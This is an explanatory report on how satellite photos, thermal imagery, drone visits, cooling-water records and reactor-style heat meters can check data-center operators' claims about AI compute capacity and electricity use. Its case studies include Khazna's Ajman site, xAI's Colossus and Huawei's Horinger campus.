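Photographs are much better at showing whether something exists on a given date than at measuring its capacity. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large developer in the Middle East, announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's later statements with images of the site.

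| Period | Khazna's statement | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Construction has begun (October 15) | A marked perimeter and disturbed ground (October 14) |
| April 2025 | The steel structures are complete (April 21) | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east (April 3) |
| May and June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, going over the foundation layer (May 28 and June 10) |
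| August 2025 | Originally due to open between July and September | Steelwork nearing completion, with foundation still exposed at the eastern end (August 22) |
| November 2025 | | A roof well under way (November 13) |

The images contradict the statement about the steel. The April photograph is not enough on its own, since it was taken 18 days before the press release, but the foundations were still in progress in late May. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The evidence on the opening date is clearer. The site had no finished roof in November, so it had not opened by September, and Khazna had already moved the first phase to December 2026.

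Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can show the foundations of the halls, and an analyst might use these to estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold. A checker who starts monitoring after the site is finished would have to look for such images in a supplier's archive.

The study's other case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI installed about 200,000 AI chips. Images from October 2025 show three substations. In 2024, the local utility published an annotated satellite image that gave the capacities of two of them, an existing one at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the planned one, so the study estimates that it adds another 150 MW. The utility's own announcement supports this estimate, as the utility was supplying 150 MW in May 2025 and expected to add 150 MW that fall. The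 method worked well only because the utility had already labeled a similar substation nearby.

Estimates from the cooling equipment at Colossus are much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but so would a reported figure that was 100 MW too high or too low.

The Memphis site also shows how images can reveal power sources that the utility meter does not measure. The study reports that permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, while photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 on the site by April 2025. It describes the excess as a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove turbines, and in July regulators approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 19, 2025 shows 12. The photographs do not show how much electricity the turbines generated, but such images would give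 reason to question a host that reported only grid power while dozens of turbines stood next to its hall.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI's computing infrastructure, are more skeptical. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is difficult to determine from them the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The study acknowledges that images cannot show hardware indoors, but supports using them to verify construction and visible infrastructure and to make broad estimates of capacity.

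These positions are closer than they sound. Heim and Pilz mostly have doubts about judging how much computing a site contains, and the Memphis case supports them. Images showed the third substation and could have shown the extra turbines, but the figure of 200,000 chips did not come from a photograph. Heim and Pilz's doubts apply less to whether a building exists or has a roof yet.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

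In a larger test, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. High-resolution images show many cooling towers and chillers on the roofs in the West and South zones but far fewer in the North zone, where one building has no discernible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than 10 times the industry-average power for the same space, so Cottier and Bye conclude that the North zone is unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

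They then apply the cooling model to the four apparently finished buildings in the other two zones and get 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 216 MW for the same four buildings once the last of them opens. Its figure is lower because Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, about 76 percent. A photograph could not have supplied that percentage, because the roofs would look the same with 50 percent or 100 percent of the racks in use.

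Estimating the number of chips requires still more assumptions. Cottier and Bye infer the type of chip in each building from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimate that the three buildings they consider operational hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They put the combined computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

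Even that estimate is good enough for some purposes. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and it would still be larger if Horinger's true capacity were at the top of the interval. But if Huawei reported either 60,000 or 120,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, we could not use the images to rule out either figure.

### Signs that a site is running

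A finished data-center building with its cooling equipment in place may still be empty inside. At one of Google's sites in Council Bluffs, Iowa, a building had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but construction continued around it and there were almost no parked cars. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* dates the start of operation to November 19, so an estimate based on the equipment alone would have been almost three months early.

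Spinning fans are better evidence that a site is operating. Many imaging satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart. Stationary objects line up in the combined picture, but fan blades move between exposures and leave colored "ghosts" around the fan. Images of Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, show these ghosts around many of the cooling fans, as well as cars parked at the entrances of Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats the combination as strong evidence that both buildings are operating, and lists the site at 133 MW of IT power. Drones can observe spinning fans more directly, and Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* uses drone images of spinning cooling-tower fans to confirm that one building in Oklahoma is operating.

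Vapor above a cooling tower is another sign that a site is operating. Epoch AI relied on it to assume that two buildings at one site were operating, in January 2023 and February 2024. Both dates are in winter, when moist air from a tower condenses most readily. On a warm, dry day a tower can run at high load without a visible plume, and air-cooled equipment never produces one. The absence of a plume is therefore weak evidence that a site is idle.

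Parked cars are the least specific clue. The Federation of American Scientists takes them to show only that staff are probably on site, and construction crews park there too. The cars are useful mainly when combined with other evidence.

At Horinger, for example, Epoch AI judged Building 1 operational on June 11, 2025, because it was structurally complete and some of its tower fans had colored artifacts. On March 5, 2026, vapor was visible above Building 1 but not above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Building 4 had fan artifacts and cars in front by May 12, and Building 5 had fan artifacts by August 18. Building 2 looked almost finished in August but showed no sign of operation. Epoch AI estimates that it will open in late December 2026, based on a local government notice and an allowance of three months for installing servers.

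All of this comes from seven high-resolution images. The record has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026, so Building 1 could have stood idle for most of those nine months unnoticed. A checker could learn much more by buying images daily. High-resolution images typically cost from a few hundred to several thousand dollars each, so one a day at $2,000 would cost about $730,000 a year. By comparison, a site like the 100 MW example costs $3.8 billion to build, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Clouds would still obscure some of the images, particularly in rainy regions.

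Daily images would show on which days the fans were turning, which would help check a host's claim to have shut a building down. They would not show how hard the computers were working. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images do not reveal fan speed, and fans turn whether a site is running at 60 or 80 percent of capacity, the ends of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites.

The dishonest host in the example reported that the site used 55,000 MWh, or 64 percent of capacity, when it had used 68,000 MWh, or 79 percent. The site's fans would have run all month at either level. The cooling model would not help either, and could mislead. If it estimated the site's IT power at 71 MW, which is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the site's maximum monthly use would appear to be about 62,000 MWh. A checker who trusted that limit would accept the false figure and reject the true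 one.

### How small a site can images reveal?

The 10 MW limit that Koopmanschap and Barten propose for detecting unconcealed sites comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. In Clymer's sample, the program found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample doesn't show how well the program detects data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range that includes the 6 to 9 MW cluster of 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart warn about. Before using such a program to search a whole country, a checker would also need to know how often it mistakes ordinary buildings for data centers.

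Small sites escape detection because their cooling equipment is not unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate this with three site sizes, assuming a round 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 MW of heat. It does so with cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of big towers next to such a small building therefore stands out.

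A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents produces about 1 MW of heat, and manufacturers' standard designs for that load use air-cooled chillers with no cooling towers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same equipment, so an analyst could see the chillers clearly and have no reason to suspect a data center.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and outdoor units like those of an ordinary air-conditioning system remove the heat. About 43 percent of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners of this kind. Sharper images would not help much at this size, because the equipment would still look like ordinary air conditioning.

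Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much of the world's AI computing can be found using public information. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the US, which held about 15 percent of the global total. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for December 3, 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing exists.

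The uncovered half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. Epoch AI added many of the sites in its database because a company, a newspaper or an existing list had already mentioned them, so the 46 percent does not measure how much could be found from satellite images alone.

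## Can thermal images show how hard a site is working?

The dishonest host's figure of 55,000 MWh for the month means an average load of 76 MW, while the true figure of 68,000 MWh means 94 MW. The fans turn at either load, so an ordinary photograph can't distinguish the two. But the site gives off 18 MW more heat at the higher load, and a thermal image records at least something related to heat.

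### From infrared radiation to temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. A thermal sensor measures how much arrives within a narrow range of wavelengths. An analyst then works backward to the surface temperature, T:

radiation at sensor = transmission × [emissivity × B(T) + (1 − emissivity) × sky radiation] + air's own radiation

B(T) is the radiation from a perfect emitter at temperature T, given by a standard formula called Planck's law. Transmission is the share of the radiation that gets through the atmosphere. Emissivity is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. A solid surface also reflects radiation from its surroundings, and the fraction it reflects is one minus its emissivity.

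Assuming the wrong emissivity can ruin the estimate. Suppose an analyst treats two roofs as perfect emitters when both are at 37°C under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23°C. A painted roof with an emissivity of 0.95 will appear to be about 35°C. A polished metal roof with an emissivity of 0.1 will appear to be about −15°C because the sensor mostly records the reflected sky.

Sunlight is a bigger problem when looking for waste heat. It can deliver about 1,000 watts per square meter at midday, or 10 MW over a 10,000 m² roof, so a dark roof on an empty building may look hotter than a pale roof on a busy one. Night images avoid direct sun, but concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours after sunset. A night image of Riyadh in SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* shows the city's roads still giving off stored heat.

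Wind cools surfaces, so the same equipment at the same load looks colder on a breezy night. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared, so the sensor records the temperature of the cloud tops instead.

Pixel size matters because a sensor averages everything within a pixel. Suppose a cooling-tower opening 10 meters across is 20°C warmer than its surroundings. It fills 0.8 percent of a 100-meter pixel and raises that pixel's average by only 0.16°C. With 3.5-meter pixels, the opening covers an area of about six pixels, and the pixels in the middle show its full temperature.

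### Which satellites work in late 2026

Two of the main sources are free and coarse, and the third is commercial and much sharper.

| | Landsat 8 and 9 | ECOSTRESS | HotSat-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | US government | NASA, on the International Space Station | SatVu, a British company |
| Thermal pixel size | 100 m | 70 m | 3.5 m |
| Area of one pixel | 10,000 m² | 4,900 m² | 12 m² |
| Return to the same place | Every 8 days between them | Irregular | To order, with one satellite |
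| Local time of images | About 10:12 a.m., with some at night | Varies | Near noon or midnight |
| Latest confirmation of service | September 2026 | Second half of 2026, judging by its image count | July 2026 |

Landsat 9 passes over a site every 16 days, according to NASA's *Landsat 9*, and Landsat 8 passes over between those visits. The US Geological Survey's *Latest in Landsat September 2026* describes both satellites as active and says volcanologists use their night images at Yellowstone. In a 30-day month, a checker would get three or four daytime images of a site, and fewer in cloudy weather.

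NASA built ECOSTRESS to measure the temperature of plants and infer from it how much water they need. *ISS ECOSTRESS*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database, indicates that the space station's drifting orbit brings the instrument over a site at different hours, so it can sample both day and night over several weeks. It covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south, which excludes Scandinavia. NASA's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026) counted 620,000 images, at a rate of more than 230 a day, and a later count in NASA's *Welcome to ECOSTRESS* is above 670,000. The extra 50,000 would take about seven months at that rate, so the instrument has evidently kept running since the spring.

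SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that commercial service began in June. The satellite records mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths than the other two. Radiation at those wavelengths rises more steeply with temperature, which helps pick out hot equipment, but in daytime reflected sunlight can be about as strong as the surface's own emission. A checker would therefore do better to order the midnight pass.

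Sharp commercial coverage is also fragile while it depends on one satellite. HotSat-2's predecessor, HotSat-1, went into orbit in June 2023 and stopped working that December, according to eoPortal, a satellite reference site. SatVu (2026) plans a second launch this year and eventually eight satellites. Other companies also sell thermal images. ESA's *constellr Overview* describes one of them, the German company constellr, which launched two thermal satellites in 2025.

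### Surface temperature and heat output

An accurate temperature still doesn't tell a checker how much heat a site is releasing. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the radiation from a surface increases with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (measured in kelvins, or K). If 10,000 m² of roof and equipment warms from 300 K to 310 K, or from about 27°C to 37°C, the extra radiation from a perfect emitter is:

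5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (310⁴ − 300⁴) × 10,000 m² ≈ 0.64 MW

At full load the example site releases about 120 MW of heat. This extra radiation accounts for about half a percent of that, and nearly all the rest leaves in moving air and water vapor.

If a site's air-cooled chillers warm the air by 10°C, their fans must move about 10,000 cubic meters of air per second to carry away 120 MW. Warm, dry air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use, so a thermal image shows the fan blades, housings and coils, and hardly any of the air. If the operator doubled the airflow while the heat output stayed the same, the air would leave only 5°C warmer and the metal around it would look cooler. A checker therefore needs the airflow as well as the temperature to estimate the heat output in megawatts.

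A widely reported study of data-center "heat islands" shows how easily people confuse surface temperature with waste heat. A team led by the University of Cambridge used NASA land-surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 to study the areas around more than 6,000 data centers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, reports increases of about 2°C on average and up to 9°C in some cases. The researchers calculated that the effect could extend about 10 km and reach up to 343 million people.

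Waste heat is too weak to explain warming on that scale. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers 314 km², so the example site's 120 MW spread over it comes to 0.4 watts per square meter. The ground radiates about 6 watts per square meter more for each degree it warms, so keeping the whole circle 2°C warmer would take roughly 3,800 MW, even if wind and evaporation carried no heat away. That is the output of more than 30 such sites, and most of the world's data centers are much smaller. The warming might well be weaker toward the edge of the circle, which would lower the total. But the waste heat leaves mostly in rising air, and much of it never warms the ground, which would raise the total.

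New buildings and paving better explain most of the increase. Grass and trees cool themselves by evaporating water. Without that cooling, a roof or parking lot in sunshine can easily become 10°C hotter than the field it replaced, even with no servers installed. Data centers also tend to go up near new warehouses, roads and substations.

The 2°C figure is a poor measure of data centers' heat output, and a checker could not use it to test a host's report. To isolate the waste heat, researchers could compare data centers with warehouses of similar size, age and roof color, preferably at night. They could also look for a jump in temperature when the servers start, months after the roof is finished. Waste heat could contribute substantially to warming close to the equipment. Spread over the area within 500 meters, 120 MW is about 150 watts per square meter, which is comparable to the sunlight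 that ground absorbs averaged over day and night.

### Running or idle?

Thermal images are more useful for telling whether equipment is on than how hard it is working, but coarse images are weak evidence even that it is on. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA-supported applied science team, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison used Landsat 8 images from the first half of 2022 to examine a data center in Atlanta. The building was visibly warmer than its surroundings, but a large empty warehouse might have looked much the same in the morning sun. Friedland and Holloway present the work as exploratory and do not estimate power.

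Sharper images show separate pieces of equipment. In December 2025, SatVu released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says that heat patterns over the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards reveal which parts of the mine were active and which were dormant. It published no meter readings or operating records for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how many of those judgments were right.

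The image was also older than SatVu's phrase "near-real-time" might suggest. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) reports that HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023, before the satellite failed. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com suggests it was the 700 MW Riot Platforms site. Even if SatVu identified every active building correctly, the image would show only that the machines were on, not whether they were mining Bitcoin or running AI.

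An image of a refinery offers slightly better support for SatVu's method. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 detected activity at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The announcement is consistent with the image, but this is a single case that the company chose to publicize.

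Drones can get much closer. SynMax, a company that tracks energy infrastructure, sells a thermal drone visit for $1,000, including the raw footage and an analysis. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes a visit to a campus in Red Oak, Texas, planned as seven buildings of 52 MW each. An industry database listed one building, DC05, as under construction with a startup date of February 28, 2026. SynMax judged from the thermal images that DC05 was already operating on January 21. It agreed with the database that DC04 was operating, and found that DC06 and DC07 were finished but not yet operating.

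If SynMax was right, a cheap flight showed that the public record was off by more than five weeks. But SynMax published no confirmation from the owner or the utility, and the heat could have come from a test. Engineers commonly test a new data center's power and cooling before customers move in, using load banks, which are in effect large electric heaters. During such a test, the outdoor equipment would be warm even though the building was doing no computing. A second visit some weeks later would help distinguish a test from normal operation, because a working data center would still be warm after a test had ended.

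SynMax's own estimates also show why a checker might want the flight. The company had used satellite images of the construction to estimate when DC05 started, and its most likely date, July 2025, was nine months after its earliest, October 2024. The thermal visit showed only that the building had started by January 21.

### The turbines at Colossus

The best-known thermal images of an AI site settled a dispute about how many of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center were running. Memphis mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were on and that the company was storing the others there.

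The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposed the turbines, then had the site photographed from the air with a thermal camera in April 2025. In its images, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off substantial heat. An ordinary photograph could not have contradicted the mayor's claim, because a stored turbine and a running one look almost identical from above.

The center publicized the images during the debate over xAI's application for an air-quality permit. In June, it gave notice of a lawsuit under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Regulators approved the 15 permanent turbines a month later. The images were only part of the pressure on xAI to remove the other turbines, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of the earlier photographs, public hearings and new grid connection.

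This was an unusually easy case for a thermal camera. Gas turbine exhaust is several hundred degrees Celsius, so a running turbine stands out against cold metal far more clearly than a slightly warm chiller does. The dispute was also over how many turbines were running, which a camera can help count. Some turbines might still have been warm after a recent shutdown, but that could hardly account for 18 extra ones. Neither xAI nor the county published operating logs showing exactly how many were running during the hour of the flight.

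The images are much less useful for estimating how much electricity is generated, because a turbine at half load is also hot. They would show a checker that a large power source was operating that the utility meter did not measure. Finding out how much it supplied would take fuel records or a meter on each generator.

### Estimating megawatts from a cooling tower

The most detailed attempts to estimate megawatts from images of cooling equipment come from the Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina that works on nuclear materials. Intelligence analysts wanted to know the output of suspected weapons plants, and waste heat is a clue to output.

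For a tower with fans, the calculation is:

heat output = airflow × [heat capacity × (exhaust temperature − outside temperature) + latent heat × (exhaust humidity − outside humidity)]

Airflow here means the mass of air leaving the tower each second. The first term in the brackets is the heat that warms the air, and the second is the heat that evaporates water.

*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a gas-fired power plant's cooling tower, which has 12 openings, each with a radius of 5 meters, that release air at 6 meters per second. If the exhaust were saturated with moisture at 30°C and the outside air were 20°C with a relative humidity of 50 percent, the tower would release about 370 MW of heat, roughly four-fifths of it through evaporation.

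A 1°C error in the exhaust temperature would change the result by about 32 MW, or 9 percent. Airflow matters just as much, since an analyst who assumed 6 meters per second when the fans delivered only 5 would overstate the heat by a fifth.

A satellite can rarely measure the exhaust temperature accurately. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009) simulates how emissivity, viewing angle and the vapor plume distort the recorded temperature, and the resulting correction table has 32,400 entries. The sensor also needs a view down into the tower, and the rim typically hides the opening completely at angles greater than about 45 degrees from vertical.

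*Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) combines these corrections with a physical model of the tower. The program starts with an estimated temperature for the hot water coming in, calculates how warm the tower should look, and adjusts the estimate until the calculated warmth matches the image. It then calculates the heat output. The analyst must supply the weather, the tower's dimensions, the water flow and, if the fans are running, the airflow.

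The laboratory tested the tower model against measurements at its own site. For one tower section with its fan on, the water cooled by 3.18°C on average, while the model predicted 3.90°C. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.20°C. With the fan off, the model's average prediction of 0.73°C was closer to the measured 0.81°C, but the typical error was 0.72°C, almost as large as the cooling itself. Heat output is proportional to this cooling when the water flow is constant, so estimates of heat output in megawatts would have the same percentage errors. Misreading temperatures from an image would add further error.

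These errors are too large for a checker to catch the dishonest host with a single image. Suppose the example site has a similar tower with a constant water flow, and the water cools by 5.6°C at full load. It would cool by about 3.5°C at the reported load of 76 MW and 4.4°C at the true load of 94 MW. The difference of about 0.8°C is smaller than the model's typical error with the fan on. Averaging many images would reduce the random part of the error but not the model's upward bias, which was 0.7°C in the fan-on test. If that bias is steady, it would mostly cancel when the checker compares the same tower from month to month, so unexplained changes should be easier to detect than a false total.

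Sobecki and colleagues got better results by measuring the visible plume with ordinary cameras rather than thermal ones. They placed eight cameras on the ground around the tower, which releases 400 to 700 MW, and used software to reconstruct the plume's volume from the pictures. A model then calculated how much heat would produce a plume of that size in the day's weather. Across 289 plume volumes, the estimate of average power was off by 6 to 12 percent, depending on which weather data they used.

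The dishonest host understated its electricity use by 19 percent, so a method with an error of 6 to 12 percent might be accurate enough to raise suspicion. But the researchers also used the plant's records of which fans were running, and a checker would have to get that information from the host or observe the fans separately. The method also fails whenever no plume is visible. In a follow-up, Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024) note that the original model could not accurately predict individual cases, and they added a neural network to improve it.

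Studies of nuclear plants support the same conclusion. At Plant Vogtle in Georgia, infrared images showed the plume's maximum temperature changing as one reactor shut down, and the changes agreed with calculations from the tower's energy balance. The plume's volume was harder to measure. According to *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, estimates from video cameras were typically 20 to 30 percent larger than the simulated volumes, and one was twice as large.

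Cooling lakes are more favorable because the heat has to pass through a water surface that the sensor can see, and water has a high, well-known emissivity. In *Measurement of Wind Speed from Cooling Lake Thermal Imagery*, the Savannah River researchers recall their finding from two power-plant lakes that the spread of temperatures across an image increases linearly with the heat leaving the surface. *Thermodynamics of partially frozen cooling lakes* (2010) reports on a gas-fired plant in Midland, Michigan, which researchers photographed from aircraft through the winter of 2008–2009. The area of ice on the plant's lake was almost linearly related to the rate at which the plant added heat.

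Few AI data centers have their own cooling lake. Most use chillers or cooling towers, and the amount of water the towers consume gives a second indication of how much heat they release.

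## What do cooling water and waste heat reveal?

Water carries heat out of a data center in two ways, and each has its own equation. When water flows past something hot and comes back warmer, the heat it has picked up is:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, about 4,190 joules for water. A cooling loop that carries away 100 MW of heat with a temperature rise of 10°C has to move about 2,400 kg of water, or 2.4 cubic meters, per second.

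That water goes around the same pipes again and again, so the water utility sees almost none of it. The water that a cooling tower evaporates does leave the site, and the host has to replace it. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.45 megajoules (MJ), so:

water evaporated = heat ÷ 2.45 MJ per kg

If evaporation removed all of a 100 MW heat load, the cooling towers would lose about 41 kg of water per second, or 147 m³ per hour. That would empty an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 hours.

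The site needs more water than this because evaporation leaves minerals behind. Operators drain some of the concentrated water, known as blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. The ratio of dissolved solids in the tower's water to those in the fresh supply is the "cycles of concentration":

water drained = water evaporated ÷ (cycles of concentration − 1)

At four cycles of concentration, cooling the 100 MW load requires draining another 49 m³ of water per hour, which brings the total supply to 196 m³ per hour. A little more water blows away as droplets.

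### Correcting for the weather

Part of a tower's heat goes into warming the air, which uses no water, and the size of that part depends on the weather. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), which models the water use of cooling towers, treats the air leaving a tower as saturated with moisture. The same assumption gives these results for 100 MW at four cycles:

| Outside air | Air leaving the tower | Heat removed by evaporation | Evaporated per hour | Supplied per hour |
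|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C, 20% humidity | 30°C | 111% | 164 m³ | 219 m³ |
| 20°C, 50% humidity | 30°C | 83% | 122 m³ | 163 m³ |
| 5°C, 80% humidity | 20°C | 63% | 92 m³ | 123 m³ |

The share exceeds 100 percent on the hot, dry day because the air leaves cooler than it entered, so evaporation must remove heat from the air too. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* assumes that closed-circuit cooling towers use no spray water at or below 0°C. A host with these towers could therefore run its chips at full load through a freezing week and buy very little water.

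A checker can get the weather from a public weather station. The temperature of the air leaving the tower matters much less here than it did for thermal images. On the 20°C day, lowering it from 30°C to 27°C raises the evaporated share only from 83 to 84 percent.

The dishonest host reported 55,000 MWh for a month in which the site used 68,000 MWh. If all the site's heat goes through cooling towers and the whole month resembles the 20°C day, each MWh evaporates 1.22 m³ of water.

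| | At the reported 55,000 MWh | At the true 68,000 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporated | 67,000 m³ | 83,000 m³ |
| Drained | 22,000 m³ | 28,000 m³ |
| Supplied | 89,000 m³ | 111,000 m³ |

The gap of 22,000 m³ in supply is large enough for a water utility to notice, but the host could plausibly say that it drained its towers more often, at 2.5 cycles instead of four, and so needed 111,000 m³ to remove much less heat. That would have sent 44,000 m³ to the sewer, but a sewer meter would show only 28,000 m³. If the supply meter were off by 2 percent and the sewer meter by 5 percent, the evaporated volume calculated from them would still be accurate to about 3 percent.

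Ignoring the weather would be a worse mistake. A checker who assumed that evaporation removed all the heat would convert 83,000 m³ of water into about 56,500 MWh of heat and find the false report convincing.

Heat that bypasses the cooling towers causes a similar error. If a tenth of the site's heat left through air-cooled units, the water figures would fall by a tenth, and the checker would need to know about those units to correct for them. But the water balance does include electricity generated on site, which the utility meter can miss, because the chips turn that electricity into heat too.

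### Who holds the water records

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) defines a site's water consumption as its water inputs minus its discharges. Consumption is the quantity that varies with the site's heat output, so a checker would ideally have records of both inputs and discharges.

For a site on the public water network, the utility normally reads the supply meter and bills from it. Sewer records are less consistent. Some utilities meter a large customer's discharge, but others estimate it from the supply, and such an estimate can't show whether the host drained its cooling towers as it claims.

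A host that draws water from a river or a well usually needs an abstraction permit, which limits how much it can take. Like a grid connection agreement, the permit can show that a claim is impossible, but it reveals little about water use in any one month. Where the authority also collects the actual volumes, they often come from the permit holder's own meter.

A checker who looks only at a data center's drinking-water account could miss most of the water it withdraws. Trellis' *Sip or guzzle* reports that Google's data center in Douglas County, Georgia, withdrew 422 million gallons (about 1.6 million m³) in 2021. Only 13.2 million gallons of that, about 3 percent, was drinking water, and the rest was treated wastewater.

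If all 1.6 million m³ went to cooling towers, the equations imply an average heat load of roughly 75 to 110 MW, depending on the weather and the cycles of concentration. Trellis gives no electricity figure for the site, so the error in that estimate is unknown. Few sites have public figures for both water and electricity. Google discloses annual water use by location, but Masanet notes that many large operators don't. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found thirteen large operators that report both water and energy efficiency, but only as averages across all their data centers. Some of them count water withdrawn, others count water consumed, and some don't make clear which they use.

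The projections that Masanet reviews allow a weaker test, since it compares one calculation with another. The highest projection assumes that US data centers in 2030 will consume 2.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of IT electricity at a PUE of 1.75, with mostly evaporative cooling. Removing all the heat by evaporation at that PUE would take 1.75 × 1.47 ≈ 2.6 liters, about 3 percent more. This close agreement supports the arithmetic. The lowest projection, 0.22 liters at a PUE of 1.04, implies that evaporation will remove only about 14 percent of the heat.

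A checker should also make sure that a published water-use figure covers only the site. Many estimates include the water used to generate the data center's electricity, and that water never passes through the site's cooling towers.

### The heat meters on research reactors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses the equation for flowing water to check a host's claims about a declared site. Research reactors can make plutonium, in amounts that depend on their power and running time. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, in *Safeguards at research reactors*, explain that a reactor below about 25 MW of thermal power cannot produce 8 kg of plutonium in a year. The agency treats 8 kg as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. In 1996, about ten reactors under its safeguards exceeded 25 MW and received extra checks, which could include power monitoring.

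The instrument, called the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, measures the temperature and flow of water in the primary cooling loop, which takes heat directly from the reactor core. It uses these readings to calculate the power at each moment and the total energy over time, for comparison with the operator's declaration (IAEA, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*). *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016) adds that the agency owns the thermometers, the acoustic flow meters and the computer that stores the readings. The computer sits in a sealed cabinet with its own backup power. The agency tests such systems for at least 90 days before installing them, and can have them send encrypted data to its offices.

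The IAEA gives no accuracy for the monitor. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) gives an accuracy of 0.5 to 1.5 percent for reactor operators' own best methods. The temperature difference is often the hard part to measure. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017), a presentation on a US research reactor, gives an expected accuracy of about 0.2°F (0.11°C) for the reactor's temperature sensors. If their errors are independent, two such sensors would contribute an error of about 1.6 percent on a loop that warms by 10°C, and twice that on a loop that warms by 5°C. Measurements on the reactor's primary and secondary loops had also given inconsistent values for its power until engineers corrected the systematic errors.

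Even a 3 percent measurement error would be small enough to catch a host that understated its electricity use by 19 percent. But the checker needs access to the pipe to place the sensors, because from farther away it can see only where the heat ends up. *Reactor monitoring and safeguards using antineutrino detectors* (2008) calls the arrangement "quite invasive". The agency doesn't use power monitors at nuclear power plants because it found them intrusive, expensive and hard to maintain for little benefit. It relies there on the operator's declared power, backed by fuel counts, seals and cameras. Satellite images can't replace sensors at the pipe. Reid and colleagues think the images may show only whether a research reactor was running when they were taken, and they show about as much of a data center.

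Unlike computer chips, reactors emit a particle that passes through almost any wall, the antineutrino. A detector can therefore measure a reactor's power without relying on its cooling system. One placed 24.5 meters from a reactor at San Onofre, California, measured the reactor's relative power to 3 percent in a week.

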